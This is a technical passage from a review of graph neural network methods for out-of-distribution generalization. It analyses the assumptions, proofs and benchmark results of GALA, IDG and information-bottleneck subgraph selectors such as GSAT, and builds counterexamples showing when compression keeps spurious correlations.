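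DisC's results are the most surprising, because it scores below ERM on both {0.8, 0.9} and {0.7, 0.9} even though they satisfy its assumption. Chen and colleagues attribute this to DisC destroying too much of the learned information, removing useful parts along with the dominant pattern. The large spread between runs suggests that training was also unstable.

On {0.7, 0.9}, GALA lost much of its accuracy when Chen and colleagues removed either the contrastive penalty or the repetition of graphs from the smaller set. Training GALA took 793 seconds on average, plus 436 for the assistant, compared with 1,128 for GREA.

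### Why the two assumptions are not enough

A pooled dataset can satisfy both assumptions and still have two explanations. Suppose the house piece disagrees with the label 10% of the time and the grid piece 20%. Either of these pairs of environments could have produced the data:

| Invariant piece | Environments (α, $\beta_e$) | Pooled | Piece more closely tied to the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| House | (0.1, 0.15) and (0.1, 0.25) | (0.1, 0.2) | House, in both environments |
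| Grid | (0.2, 0.05) and (0.2, 0.15) | (0.2, 0.1) | House, in both environments |

In each row, the spurious piece's relation to the label changes between environments, so variation sufficiency holds. The order of the two entropies stays the same across environments, so variation consistency holds too. Both rows describe the same graphs with the same labels, and the pooled pairs look different only because α always refers to the invariant piece.

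The appendix proof of Chen and colleagues covers this example, since it starts from any pooled pair (α, β) and does not require the two values to be equal. Variation consistency therefore excludes the example with two rates of 20% but leaves many other unidentifiable cases.

Variation sufficiency cannot separate them either. Pooled two-piece data with error rates of 10% and 20% have the same distribution as data from a single environment with those rates, so the variation that the assumption requires cannot be detected in the pooled graphs. Real graphs may be more informative, for example if the compounds a laboratory tested share a distinctive scaffold.

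GALA's guarantee, Theorem 4.1 in the paper, adds a third condition. For the most predictive spurious subgraphs in the positive and negative sets,

$$I(G_s^p; G_s^n \,|\, Y) = 0$$

Read literally, this condition excludes nothing, for the same reason that CIGA's inner term is zero. The proof requires a stronger reading, that spurious subgraphs from the two sets have nothing in common when their graphs have the same label. Under this reading, the condition breaks the tie.

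An ideal assistant trained on the pooled data predicts from the house piece, because that piece matches the label more often. The house piece therefore matches the label in every graph in the positive set and in none in the negative set, while the grid piece matches it 80% of the time in both. If we take two graphs with the same label, one from each set, their house pieces never match each other, while their grid pieces match 68% of the time. GALA therefore selects the grid piece.

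This is correct if the grid piece is invariant. The spurious house pieces then have nothing in common across the two sets, as the condition requires. If the house piece is invariant, GALA selects the spurious piece, and the condition fails because the spurious grid pieces match across the sets. The example therefore doesn't contradict the theorem, but checking the theorem's third condition requires knowing which piece is spurious. Chen and colleagues describe this condition as a consequence of variation sufficiency, but the example shows that it doesn't follow.

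With an ideal assistant, GALA thus assumes, as DisC does, that the dominant part is spurious. Yet it did well on {0.8, 0.6}, where the invariant part dominates. Chen and colleagues argue that the assistant learns both parts from such data, and they report that the invariant motif predicted the label similarly well in the positive and negative sets. An ideal assistant would not produce such a split, so the good result must depend on how real networks learn. The penalty also had little room to improve the result on that dataset, because XGNN was already within a point of the oracle.

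The validation data supply further information. Chen and colleagues generated them with a weaker spurious correlation, of strength

$$b_v = \max(1/3,\; b - 0.2)$$

The validation strengths are therefore 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.7 for the four datasets, in table order. Another sentence in the paper's appendix conflicts with this formula by describing the validation data as unbiased. Such a labelled sample is in effect a second environment. It would break the tie between the two rows above, because the grid piece's correlation would weaken in one case and the house piece's in the other.

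Every method could use this information, since Chen and colleagues chose settings and stopping times by validation accuracy. For GALA, they also used it to choose the type of assistant, how to form the sets and the number of repetitions. ERM scored only 42.73% on {0.7, 0.9} with the same validation data, so validation alone does not explain GALA's advantage. On that dataset, the shortcut is as strong in validation as the invariant correlation nominally is, so validation accuracy is a weak guide. On the other three datasets, the invariant motif is clearly the better predictor in validation.

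The validation data for the coloured digits, CMNIST-sp, are even more informative, because the colour disagrees with the label 90% of the time, as it does in the test set. In the training set, the colour disagrees with the label only 15% of the time and the label is flipped 25% of the time, the same rates as in the pooled environment (0.25, 0.15). GALA scored 68.94% and ERM 21.56%, while a model that ignored the colour could score at most 75%. GALA's training clearly helped, but the validation data already showed that the colour was unreliable.

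Real environment labels would also resolve the ambiguity, even with only two environments, as would auxiliary information of the kind Lin and colleagues use or reliable knowledge of which correlation is stronger. The pooled training graphs alone don't contain enough information to resolve it.

### Representation norms in place of environments

*Quantifying Distributional Invariance in Causal Subgraph for IRM-Free Graph Generalization* (Qiu, Zou and colleagues, 2025) instead assumes that causal subgraphs look much the same in every environment while the rest of the graph varies. In Motif, for example, the same three motifs recur, but the bases change. The paper's method, IDG (invariant distribution generalization), looks for these recurring subgraphs without inferring environments or comparing errors between them.

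The criterion measures how much the distribution of a subgraph changes between environments e and e′. If d is a distance between distributions, then

$$\Delta(G') = d\big(P_e(G'), P_{e'}(G')\big)$$

and the main theorem claims that $\Delta(G_c) < \Delta(G')$ for any other subgraph G′. It assumes that $G_c$ alone determines the label and that environments affect $G_s$ more than $G_c$. If G′ consists of $G_c$ plus some spurious parts, the argument is straightforward, because adding a part that varies more increases the total change. Much of this conclusion is already in the assumption.

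The argument fails when G′ leaves out some of $G_c$. Under standard distances such as total variation, part of a subgraph can't shift more than the whole. The proof avoids this by switching to the joint distribution of the subgraph and the label, which is a different quantity from Δ. An entirely spurious subgraph is also a problem for the theorem. In two-piece graphs, grids and hexagons are equally common in every environment, so Δ is zero for both the spurious piece and the invariant one.

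IDG estimates the shift without environment labels by using the length, or norm, of the vector that the GNN computes. Qiu and colleagues trained a GNN with ERM on two Motif datasets and on Graph-SST2, a set of sentences converted to graphs. The norms were smaller on the shifted test graphs than on the training graphs. They then replaced a growing share of each graph's edges with random ones, keeping the number of edges constant. The norms and accuracy fell as the share increased.

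The proposed explanation is that trained weight matrices are approximately low-rank, so they amplify a few directions and shrink the others. Qiu and colleagues found this pattern in the singular values of a three-layer GIN. For example, if a matrix multiplies the first coordinate by 3 and the second by 0.1, a familiar input of (1, 0) produces an output with a norm of 3, and an unfamiliar input of (0, 1) produces one with a norm of 0.1.

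Like DIR, IDG scores the edges and keeps a fixed share of them, usually half. The predictor minimizes the ordinary prediction loss. The extractor minimizes

$$\mathrm{CE}(\hat{Y}_Z, Y) - \lambda_1 \log \lVert H_Z \rVert_2 + \lambda_2 L_{comp}$$

Z is the selected subgraph, $H_Z$ is its vector and CE is the cross-entropy loss. The last term pushes the edge scores towards 0 or 1. With the published setting $\lambda_1 = 0.1$, doubling the norm lowers the loss by about 0.07. IDG alternates between updating the extractor and the predictor, so the predictor cannot reduce this loss by enlarging all its vectors.

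The experiments with norms compare familiar graphs with unfamiliar ones, but the extractor learns only from training graphs. A shortcut that is common in those graphs is also familiar, so it can produce a large norm. The method should therefore work best when spurious parts vary across the training graphs and causal parts do not. The earlier proof still applies, because identical pooled data produce identical norms whichever part is invariant.

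On Motif with unfamiliar bases, IDG scored 82.53%, compared with 75.51% for the best earlier method and 63.80% for ERM. With unfamiliar sizes, it scored 73.23%, slightly below the best earlier method's 74.95% but far above ERM's 53.46%. But the ERM baseline may be unusually weak, since Sui and colleagues, who also used GIN, measured 81.44% for ERM on what appears to be the same base-shift test.

Removing the norm term from IDG lowered accuracy from 77.83% to 76.12% on Motif with unfamiliar bases and from 55.32% to 49.64% on coloured digits. Adding the term to an ordinary GNN without an extractor did not help on either dataset. The Motif figures are inconsistent with the main results, which give IDG 82.53%, and the ERM score listed beside them is the one for unfamiliar sizes, not bases. If the comparison is otherwise sound, most of IDG's advantage on Motif comes from its extractor and training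 procedure. The norm term also raised the share of true motif edges that IDG recovered, from 40% to 44% with unfamiliar bases and from 26% to 30% with unfamiliar sizes.

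## The information bottleneck as a subgraph selector

DIR finds its subgraph by swapping parts between graphs, and CIGA and GALA find theirs by comparing graphs with the same label. An information bottleneck needs neither step. It rewards the selected subgraph for information about the label and penalizes it for information about the graph it came from:

$$\max_{G_S} \; I(G_S; Y) - \beta\, I(G_S; G)$$

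$G_S$, with a capital S, is the selected subgraph, while $G_s$ is the spurious one. The weight β is the penalty for each bit of information that $G_S$ carries about the graph, and its useful values lie between 0 and 1. At β = 0, keeping the entire graph is optimal. Since $G_S$ depends on the label Y only through G, it can't contain more information about Y than about G. Above β = 1, any informative selection therefore has a negative score, and the best choice is one that carries no information.

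### Why limiting information differs from limiting size

Two selections of the same size can carry different amounts of information. Suppose each of ten pairs of nodes is connected independently with probability 0.5. Knowing which pairs are connected gives 10 bits of information. An extractor that always keeps the same seven pairs passes on 7 bits. If it instead deletes each edge at random with probability 0.3, it keeps the same number of edges on average but passes on only 4.9 bits, because the predictor can't distinguish pairs that were never connected from pairs whose edge was deleted.

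A large subgraph can also carry little information about the input graph. If every molecule in a dataset contains the same 20-atom scaffold, selecting that scaffold reveals nothing about which molecule it came from, while a single atom that is equally likely to be any of four elements carries 2 bits.

Miao, Liu and Li, who introduced the best-known bottleneck selector in 2022, point out that the groups that make a molecule soluble, such as −OH and −NH₂, are similar in size, while those that make it insoluble range from a single chlorine atom to a fragment with ten carbons. Several such groups can also be scattered across one molecule. So selecting a fixed share of edges, as DIR does, or requiring the selection to be connected would suit only some of these molecules.

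### From speech signals to graphs

The idea is older than graph neural networks. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, asked how to compress a signal when only some of its content matters. A transcript of speech, for example, has far lower entropy than the sound wave but preserves the words. They look for a compressed code $\tilde{X}$ of a signal X that still predicts a second variable Y:

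$$\min \; I(\tilde{X}; X) - \beta\, I(\tilde{X}; Y)$$

Here β multiplies the information about Y, so a large β favours detail. In the graph versions a large β favours compression. The optimal code satisfies

$$p(\tilde{x}|x) = \frac{p(\tilde{x})}{Z(x, \beta)} \exp\Big(-\beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big[p(y|x)\,\|\,p(y|\tilde{x})\big]\Big)$$

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q) = \sum P \log (P/Q)$, which is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The code therefore groups inputs that predict Y in similar ways, however different they look otherwise. Solving for it requires the joint distribution of X and Y, which nobody has for molecules and their properties. Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, made the idea practical for neural networks by optimizing a bound on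 the objective in place of the objective itself.

Two teams applied the information bottleneck to graphs in 2020. One of them, Wu, Ren and colleagues (a different team from those behind DIR and EERM), compresses the vectors of individual nodes in one large network in *Graph Information Bottleneck*. The usual bounds require independent examples, but the nodes of a network are not independent, so the team assumes that a node depends on the rest of the network only through the nodes within a few steps of it. The information penalty then splits into one part for structure and one for features.

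The graph information bottleneck (GIB) model builds on graph attention networks (GAT), which weight each neighbour's message. In each layer, it samples the neighbours that send messages to a node, then samples the node's new vector from a Gaussian distribution. In one version, GIB-Bern, each neighbour has its own probability φ of being sampled, and the structural penalty is the divergence between a Bernoulli distribution with probability φ and one with a fixed probability α. The 2022 subgraph selector has a penalty of the same form.

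Wu and colleagues tested robustness to adversarial attacks, which change a few edges or features to make the model misclassify a chosen node. On Pubmed, a citation network, one change after training reduced GAT's accuracy on the attacked nodes to 41.0%, while GIB-Bern's was 76.0%. With four changes, the two were about equal, at 31.0% and 31.5%. On Citeseer, another citation network, GIB-Bern did worse than GAT when the attack came before training. Editing a familiar network is different from moving to a new environment, so these results don't show whether the model tolerates a distribution shift.

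The second team, Yu, Xu and colleagues, applied the bottleneck to subgraphs. *Graph Information Bottleneck for Subgraph Recognition* defines the IB-subgraph as the solution of the objective at the start of this section. A GNN computes node vectors, and a small network turns each vector into a probability that the node belongs to the subgraph. The sum of the node vectors, weighted by these probabilities, represents the subgraph. As in GREA, the node vectors are computed from the entire graph, so they can contain information about unselected neighbours.

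To penalize I(G_S;G), Yu and colleagues estimate it with a formula by Donsker and Varadhan:

$$I(G; G_S) = \sup_f \; \mathbb{E}_{P(G, G_S)}\big[f(G, G_S)\big] - \log \mathbb{E}_{P(G)P(G_S)}\big[e^{f(G, G_S)}\big]$$

The function f is another network, trained to give high scores to a graph paired with its own subgraph and low scores to a graph paired with a different graph's subgraph. The better it can do this, the more information the subgraphs carry about their graphs. Training alternates between several steps that improve f and one step that updates the extractor and the predictor. Any given f provides only a lower bound on this information, so a poorly trained f can underestimate how much an informative subgraph carries.

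An additional loss term pushes neighbouring nodes to be either both selected or both left out, which stabilizes training and favours compact subgraphs. This term would discourage a selection like aspirin's two separate groups.

The method raised accuracy in all 16 combinations of four standard datasets and four backbones, by 0.5 to 7.4 points, with standard deviations of roughly 3 to 11 points. These datasets had no deliberate shift. Yu and colleagues also tested the method on MUTAG after adding 30% redundant edges to the molecules. Accuracy was 68.4%, compared with 61.7% for an ordinary GNN, but only 69% of the edges in the selected subgraphs were original. If the redundant edges equal 30% of the originals, 77% of the edges in the noisy graph are original, so a random selection would have contained a larger share of original edges than the method's selection did.

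### Two bounds that make the objective trainable

Neither mutual information term in the objective can be computed exactly for graphs. Alemi and colleagues replace the first term with a lower bound and the second with an upper bound, which gives a lower bound on the whole objective that can be maximized instead.

For the first term, let $P_\theta(Y|G_S)$ be the predictor's estimate of the label's probability. The definition of mutual information gives

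$$I(G_S; Y) = H(Y) + \mathbb{E}\big[\log P(Y|G_S)\big]$$

with the true conditional probability inside the logarithm. Putting the predictor's estimate in its place changes the expectation by a KL divergence, which can't be negative:

$$I(G_S; Y) = H(Y) + \mathbb{E}\big[\log P_\theta(Y|G_S)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(P(Y|G_S)\,\|\,P_\theta(Y|G_S))\big] \geq H(Y) + \mathbb{E}\big[\log P_\theta(Y|G_S)\big]$$

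The extractor and predictor do not affect H(Y), and the remaining expectation is the negative of the usual cross-entropy loss. Ordinary training on the selected subgraph therefore maximizes the bound. For example, two equally common labels have an entropy of 0.693 nats. If the cross-entropy is 0.2 nats, the subgraph contains at least 0.493 nats of information about the label.

For the second term, the extractor defines a distribution $P_\phi(G_S|G)$ over the subgraphs of each graph. The mutual information is the average divergence between this distribution and the overall distribution $P(G_S)$. Computing $P(G_S)$ would require averaging over all possible graphs, so the method substitutes a simple distribution Q, known as a prior:

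$$I(G_S; G) = \mathbb{E}_G\big[\mathrm{KL}(P_\phi(G_S|G)\,\|\,Q(G_S))\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(P(G_S)\,\|\,Q(G_S)\big) \leq \mathbb{E}_G\big[\mathrm{KL}(P_\phi(G_S|G)\,\|\,Q(G_S))\big]$$

The inequality holds for every Q, but the bound is close only if Q resembles the true distribution of selected subgraphs. Yu and colleagues thought it too hard to find a reasonable prior over subgraphs, which is why they used the Donsker–Varadhan estimate. With a prior, the complete loss is

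$$\min_{\theta, \phi} \; -\mathbb{E}\big[\log P_\theta(Y|G_S)\big] + \beta\, \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(P_\phi(G_S|G)\,\|\,Q(G_S))\big]$$

### How GSAT selects edges

Miao and colleagues proposed the selector GSAT (graph stochastic attention) in *Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism*. It minimizes this loss by deleting edges at random. A GNN computes a vector for every node. For each edge, a small network takes the vectors of the two endpoints and outputs a probability $p_{uv}$ of keeping the edge. GSAT then draws a weight $\alpha_{uv}$ for the edge, ideally 1 with probability $p_{uv}$ and 0 otherwise.

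Such a draw has no useful gradient, so GSAT uses a smooth substitute, the Gumbel-softmax trick. For a choice between two outcomes it amounts to

$$\alpha_{uv} = \mathrm{sigmoid}\left(\frac{1}{\tau}\left[\log\frac{p_{uv}}{1 - p_{uv}} + \log\frac{\epsilon}{1 - \epsilon}\right]\right)$$

where ε is a random number between 0 and 1. The randomness now comes from ε, so gradients can pass through $p_{uv}$. With p = 0.7 and the temperature τ = 1 that Miao and colleagues use, ε = 0.2 gives a weight of 0.37 and ε = 0.9 gives 0.95. The weight exceeds 0.5 with probability exactly p. A lower temperature would push the weights closer to 0 and 1. At τ = 1, training mostly weakens edges without removing them, and a weakened edge still reveals that it exists. The noise therefore hides somewhat less than the bound assumes.

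Next, the same GNN encodes the graph again, multiplying the message along each edge by its weight, and a final layer predicts the label. GSAT recomputes the node vectors after the deletions, so they include no messages from deleted edges. All the nodes stay, however, so their features and number still reach the readout. For molecules and digit graphs, Miao and colleagues give each node a keep probability and multiply the draws for an edge's two nodes. If both probabilities are 0.7, the edge survives 49% of the time.

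The prior Q keeps every possible edge with the same probability r. The divergence from it is a sum of one cost per edge, plus a constant that comes from pairs of nodes without an edge and that training can't change. An edge with keep probability p costs

$$d(p) = p \ln\frac{p}{r} + (1 - p)\ln\frac{1 - p}{1 - r}$$

At the default r = 0.7, this gives:

| Probability of keeping the edge | Penalty, nats |
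|---|---|
| near 0 | 1.204 |
| 0.3 | 0.339 |
| 0.5 | 0.087 |
| 0.7 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.116 |
| near 1 | 0.357 |

The penalty for deleting an edge with certainty is more than three times the penalty for keeping it with certainty, and the penalty is zero when the edge is kept with probability p = 0.7. The penalty therefore adds noise to the graph without forcing the subgraph to be small.

GSAT sets β to one divided by the number of edges, so the penalty is an average per edge. In a graph with 30 edges, six of which form the motif, keeping every edge with certainty gives a penalty of 0.357 nats. Keeping the motif with certainty and each other edge with probability 0.7 gives 0.071 nats. Keeping only the motif and deleting everything else, as a chemist might want, gives the highest penalty of the three, 1.03 nats.

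The prediction loss determines which edges are protected from the noise. If each motif edge survives with probability 0.7, all six survive together only 12% of the time, so the predictor often receives a damaged motif. Raising the six probabilities to 0.99 brings this to 94%. Edges that don't help the prediction stay near 0.7, because raising their probabilities wouldn't reduce the prediction loss. After training, GSAT ranks the edges by p and takes the top-ranked ones as the selected subgraph.

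This behaviour depends on r. At r = 0.5, the penalty is the same for keeping an edge as for deleting it. At r = 0.3, the two penalties are the reverse of those at 0.7, which favours small subgraphs. Miao and colleagues start with r at 0.9 and lower it by 0.1 every ten epochs until it reaches 0.7, or 0.5 on two of the datasets. On Spurious-Motif, they found the best results mostly with r between 0.5 and 0.9, and worse or more variable results with r near zero. The penalty also did better than an ordinary sparsity penalty, even after they tuned the sparsity penalty's strength.

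The penalty is a very loose bound on information. In a graph with 25 nodes and 35 edges, 265 pairs have no edge, and at r = 0.7 each contributes 1.204 nats to the constant, for a total of 319 nats. But a subgraph can't contain more information than it takes to identify its graph, which is only 9.8 nats for 18,000 equally likely graphs. The bound is loose because the prior favors much denser graphs than real ones. This doesn't affect the gradients, but a low penalty is not evidence that the subgraph contains little information.

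### Noise and deterministic selection

The extractor of Yu and colleagues is deterministic after training, so the same graph always yields the same subgraph. The last term in $I(G_S; G) = H(G_S) - H(G_S|G)$ is therefore zero, and the penalty applies only to the entropy of the subgraphs. There are fewer small graphs than large ones, so the easiest way to lower this entropy is to select smaller subgraphs. Three labelled nodes can form eight graphs, which limits the entropy to 3 bits, while five can form 1,024, which raises the limit to 10. Miao and colleagues conclude that the deterministic version tends towards small subgraphs, while GSAT lowers the mutual information mainly by raising $H(G_S|G)$. Tishby and colleagues noted in 1999 that the entropy of the code is normally the wrong quantity to minimize.

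The deterministic method is also slow because it has to retrain the network f throughout. In experiments by Miao and colleagues, it took about 150 hours for 100 epochs on a dataset of molecules tested against HIV, while GSAT took about 15 minutes.

*Conditional Graph Information Bottleneck for Molecular Relational Learning* (2023) describes VGIB (variational graph information bottleneck), a 2022 successor to the method of Yu and colleagues, as injecting Gaussian noise into the node vectors to control how much information passes from the original graph. *Interpretable Prototype-based Graph Information Bottleneck* (2023) uses a similar step, in which a small network computes a probability for each node and the model replaces more of the node's vector with noise when the node is less informative. This later method adds the noise after message passing, so a node with little noise can still carry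 information about a neighbour with a lot of noise. GSAT avoids this by encoding the graph again.

### Accuracy on Spurious-Motif

Miao and colleagues ran GSAT on DIR's backbone to compare the two methods. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, with standard deviations in brackets. The first four rows are the figures that DIR's developers published.

| Method | b = 0.5 | b = 0.7 | b = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
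| ERM | 39.69 (1.73) | 38.93 (1.74) | 33.61 (1.02) |
| V-REx | 39.43 (2.69) | 39.08 (1.56) | 34.81 (2.04) |
| IRM | 41.30 (1.28) | 40.16 (1.74) | 35.12 (2.71) |
| DIR | 45.50 (2.15) | 43.36 (1.64) | 39.87 (0.56) |
| GSAT | 53.27 (5.12) | 56.50 (3.96) | 53.11 (4.64) |
| GSAT, starting from a trained GNN | 43.27 (4.58) | 42.51 (5.32) | 45.76 (5.32) |

At b = 0.9, GSAT's accuracy is 19.5 points higher than ERM's and 13.2 points higher than DIR's, although GSAT neither infers environments nor recombines graphs. Its accuracy barely changes with the bias, whereas ERM's falls six points between b = 0.5 and b = 0.9. GSAT still misclassifies nearly half the test graphs at every bias, plausibly because the test graphs are larger.

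The last row shows that GSAT's accuracy was 7 to 14 points lower when it fine-tuned a GNN that had already learned the task than when it trained one from scratch. Such a GNN may already depend on the base graph, in which case the prediction loss would keep the noise low on the base's edges. On other backbones, fine-tuning sometimes helped.

The ablations, which use GIN as the backbone, separate the effect of the noise from that of the penalty. Removing the noise means using the probability p itself as the edge weight, and removing the penalty means setting β to zero.

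| Variant | b = 0.5 | b = 0.7 | b = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIN alone | 39.87 (1.30) | 39.04 (1.62) | 38.57 (2.31) |
| GSAT | 51.86 (5.51) | 49.12 (3.29) | 44.22 (5.57) |
| No penalty | 45.97 (8.37) | 49.67 (7.01) | 49.84 (5.45) |
| No noise | 40.34 (2.77) | 41.90 (3.70) | 37.98 (2.64) |
| Neither | 43.41 (8.05) | 45.88 (9.54) | 42.25 (9.77) |

Noise helped throughout. With the penalty in place it added 6 to 12 points, and without the penalty 3 to 8.

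The case for the penalty is weaker. Adding it to the noise raised accuracy by 5.9 points at b = 0.5, made almost no difference at 0.7 and lowered accuracy by 5.6 points at 0.9. Miao and colleagues' claim that performance drops significantly without the penalty holds for how well the edge scores locate the motif, but it holds for accuracy only at b = 0.5, the dataset on which they tuned the settings for all three datasets. With PNA, a more elaborate backbone, the penalty helped at every bias, by 3 to 9 points, though PNA alone matched or beat GSAT.

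Without noise, the penalty lowered accuracy by 3 to 4 points and left the model within 3 points of plain GIN, as the theory predicts. A fixed weight of 0.7 on every edge removes no information, so the penalty only pushes the model towards an ordinary GNN with weaker messages.

### Later selectors

Much of the work since 2022 keeps this design and changes what the selector receives or where it adds noise. According to the survey *Graph Learning* (2025), the 2023 method LRI (learnable randomness injection) uses a Gaussian prior as well as GSAT's Bernoulli one. *Conditional Graph Information Bottleneck* selects the core of one molecule based on a second molecule it interacts with, since the part that matters can depend on the partner. *Self-Explainable Temporal Graph Networks based on Graph Information Bottleneck* (2024) extends the approach to graphs that change over time.

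*i-WiViG* (2025) uses GSAT's edge selector in a GNN for images. Its account of r matches the calculation above, with all weights settling at r unless the prediction loss raises some of them. But its summary of the bottleneck reverses a sign and maximizes the subgraph's information about the input graph, which would train the selector to keep every edge.

Other researchers use bottlenecks to detect unfamiliar graphs rather than to predict their labels correctly. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) describes GOODAT, which learns a mask over the test graphs while the trained GNN stays fixed, and needs no access to the original training data. It also covers TIDE, which works on nodes and separates the information contained only in the features, only in the structure, and jointly in both. TIDE keeps the joint information relevant to the label and suppresses the other two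 kinds as potentially spurious. *What Information Matters?* (2026) also uses a three-part decomposition for detection, starting from the node-level objective of 2020 with features and structure as a joint input. These methods select among kinds of information, which choosing edges alone can't do.

*Pruning Spurious Subgraphs for Graph Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2025) addresses generalization more directly by regularizing the selector to remove spurious edges while preserving those of the invariant subgraph. GSAT's penalty, by contrast, applies the same formula to every edge. The pruning method assumes that the invariant subgraph determines the label up to independent noise and that its relation to the label is the same in all training environments.

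*A Recipe for Causal Graph Regression* (2025) applies the bottleneck to numeric labels, such as a molecule's solubility. The lower bound on I(G_S;Y) still holds, and if the predictor's distribution is a Gaussian with fixed variance, the cross-entropy becomes the squared error plus a constant. But the paper treats the bottleneck as only one component, arguing that compression removes redundant information without guaranteeing that what remains is causal, and that isolating the causal part requires additional interventions.

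## When limiting information removes spurious correlations

An information bottleneck has no term for causes or environments, so it isn't obvious why it would drop a shortcut that predicts the label well. *Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism* gives a proof that it does (Theorem 4.1). The proof fails when labels are noisy, and its premises exclude PIIF, the case where the spurious part adds information about the label.

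### The premises of GSAT's theorem

The theorem assumes that every graph G contains a subgraph $G_S^*$ that determines the label up to noise:

$$Y = f(G_S^*) + \epsilon$$

Here f is deterministic and invertible, and the noise ε is independent of G. Under these assumptions, selecting $G_S^*$ maximizes $I(G_S; Y) - \beta I(G_S; G)$ for any β from 0 to 1.

Invertibility means that no two subgraphs lead to the same label value. Spurious-Motif meets this condition if we ignore the random node features, since each class has its own motif. Many chemical properties don't meet it. In an example from the same paper, both −OH and −NH₂ make a molecule soluble, so knowing that a molecule is soluble doesn't reveal which group it has.

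The premise about noise requires that nothing in the graph predict the labelling errors ε. PIIF violates this premise because, as in the earlier example, a laboratory adds a side chain to the compounds that proved active, so the side chain predicts ε. The theorem therefore covers only FIIF, where the rest of the graph provides no further information about the label once $G_S^*$ is known.

Even then, $G_S^*$ need not be the only optimum. If each motif in Spurious-Motif always appeared with its own base (b = 1), the base would also determine the label and would score exactly as well as the motif.

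### Where the proof fails

Miao and colleagues use the chain rule for mutual information to rewrite the objective:

$$I(G_S; Y) - \beta I(G_S; G) = (1-\beta)\, I(G; Y) - (1-\beta)\, I(G; Y|G_S) - \beta\, I(G; G_S|Y)$$

The choice of subgraph doesn't affect I(G;Y), and the two terms after it can only lower the score, so any subgraph that makes both terms zero is optimal. I(G;Y|G_S) is the information about the label that G contains but G_S does not. It is zero for $G_S^*$, because only ε remains unexplained and G doesn't predict ε.

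I(G;G_S|Y) is the detail in the selection that the label doesn't account for. The paper argues that this is zero as well, because $G_S^* = f^{-1}(Y - \epsilon)$ and ε is independent of G. But $G_S^*$ is a part of G, so anyone who knows G also knows $G_S^*$:

$$I(G; G_S^*|Y) = H(G_S^*|Y) - H(G_S^*|G, Y) = H(G_S^*|Y)$$

This is zero only if the label determines the subgraph, which noise normally prevents. The mistake is to treat the noise ε as independent of G even after the label is known. For example, if a cycle stands for −1 but a graph with a cycle has the label +1, the noise must have flipped the label.

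A small counterexample satisfies every premise of the theorem. Suppose a house stands for +1 and a cycle for −1, both are equally common, and 25% of the labels are flipped at random. The causal piece then contains 0.189 bits of information about the label and 1 bit about the graph, so selecting it scores 0.189 − β. Selecting nothing scores 0, so the empty subgraph is better when β is above 0.189, although the theorem guarantees that the causal piece is optimal up to β = 1. Randomly deleting the piece, with the same probability for either shape, doesn't change the threshold, because the score is then an average of the scores with and without it.

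The theorem is correct when there is no noise. The causal subgraph then contains all the information about the label and no other information, and its score of (1 − β)H(Y) is the highest possible.

These thresholds apply to the exact objective. GSAT minimizes a loose bound with a different scale, so they don't translate into recommended settings.

### What the objective selects from two-piece graphs

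In the pooled two-piece data (0.25, 0.15), a case of PIIF, the invariant house piece disagrees with the label 25% of the time and the spurious grid piece 15% of the time. The invariant piece contains 0.189 bits about the label, the spurious piece 0.390 and the two together 0.489. Either piece alone contains 1 bit about the graph, because its two shapes are equally common. Together they contain 1.910 bits, slightly less than 2 because the shapes are correlated. (This counts only which shapes are present, not how they are joined.) The scores follow by arithmetic:

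| β | Invariant piece only | Spurious piece only | Both pieces | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.139 | 0.340 | **0.393** | 0 |
| 0.20 | −0.011 | **0.190** | 0.107 | 0 |
| 0.50 | −0.311 | −0.110 | −0.466 | **0** |

Adding the invariant piece to the spurious one provides another 0.098 bits about the label and 0.910 bits about the graph, which improves the objective only if β is below about 0.108. Between 0.108 and 0.390, it is best to keep only the spurious piece. Above 0.390, it is best to keep nothing, so no value of β selects the invariant piece alone.

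With the error rates swapped to (0.15, 0.25), the same range of β keeps only the invariant piece. The objective then selects correctly, but only because the invariant correlation happens to be stronger.

An ideal predictor that sees both pieces follows the stronger one whenever they disagree, so it makes the same predictions as it would from the stronger piece alone. If the spurious piece disagrees with the label 80% of the time in the test environment, the predictor's accuracy is therefore 20% on the first dataset and 85% on the second at every β below 0.390. Compression yields a cleaner subgraph in the second dataset, but it can raise accuracy only if a real network would otherwise misuse the weaker piece.

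In experiments, too, the result depends on which correlation is stronger. Halder, Dissanayake and Dutta (2025), in *Learning Invariant Graph Representations Through Redundant Information*, reran the two-piece benchmark with three labels. GSAT beat ERM by 3.9 and 4.5 points on the two datasets where the invariant correlation was stronger, and trailed it by 4.1 and 5.6 points on the two where the spurious correlation was stronger. The gains may not come from GSAT's penalty, since an extractor trained without one did even better in Chen and colleagues' original runs.

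FIIF is more favourable. In Spurious-Motif at b = 0.9, the motif contains 1.58 bits about the label and, again ignoring node features, 1.58 bits about the graph. Adding the base provides 0.57 more bits about the graph but none about the label, so even a very small β removes it. The base alone contains as many bits about the graph as the motif, but only 1.02 about the label. The motif is therefore the best choice for every β between 0 and 1.

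A large penalty can still favour a shortcut under FIIF if the invariant part varies within a class. Suppose six functional groups are equally common, and three of them always make a compound active while the other three never do. The scaffold has two forms, which match the label 95% of the time. The group provides 1 bit of information about the label and 2.58 bits about the graph. The scaffold provides 0.71 bits about the label and 1 bit about the graph. The objective selects the scaffold when the penalty weight β is between about 0.18 and 0.71. A bottleneck on vectors could avoid this by giving all three active groups the same code, but a subgraph selector can only keep a group or drop it.

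So whether the bottleneck removes a shortcut depends on the causal case, on which correlation is stronger and on β.

### Why discarding information is not enough

Federici, Tomioka and Forré (2021), in *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts*, reach a similar conclusion for data of any kind. They use a variable t to mark whether an example belongs to the training or the test data, and split the distribution shift into two parts:

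$$I(X, Y; t) = I(X; t) + I(Y; t|X)$$

The variable t indicates whether an example comes from the training or test data. I(X;t) measures covariate shift, the change in the inputs between the two, and I(Y;t|X) measures concept shift, the change in the relation between input and label. If α is the smaller of the training and test shares of the data, then any model's training and test errors add up to at least $I(Y;t|X)/(1-\alpha)$, where error is the KL divergence from the true label probabilities. Under concept shift, a model with zero training error must therefore make errors on the test data.

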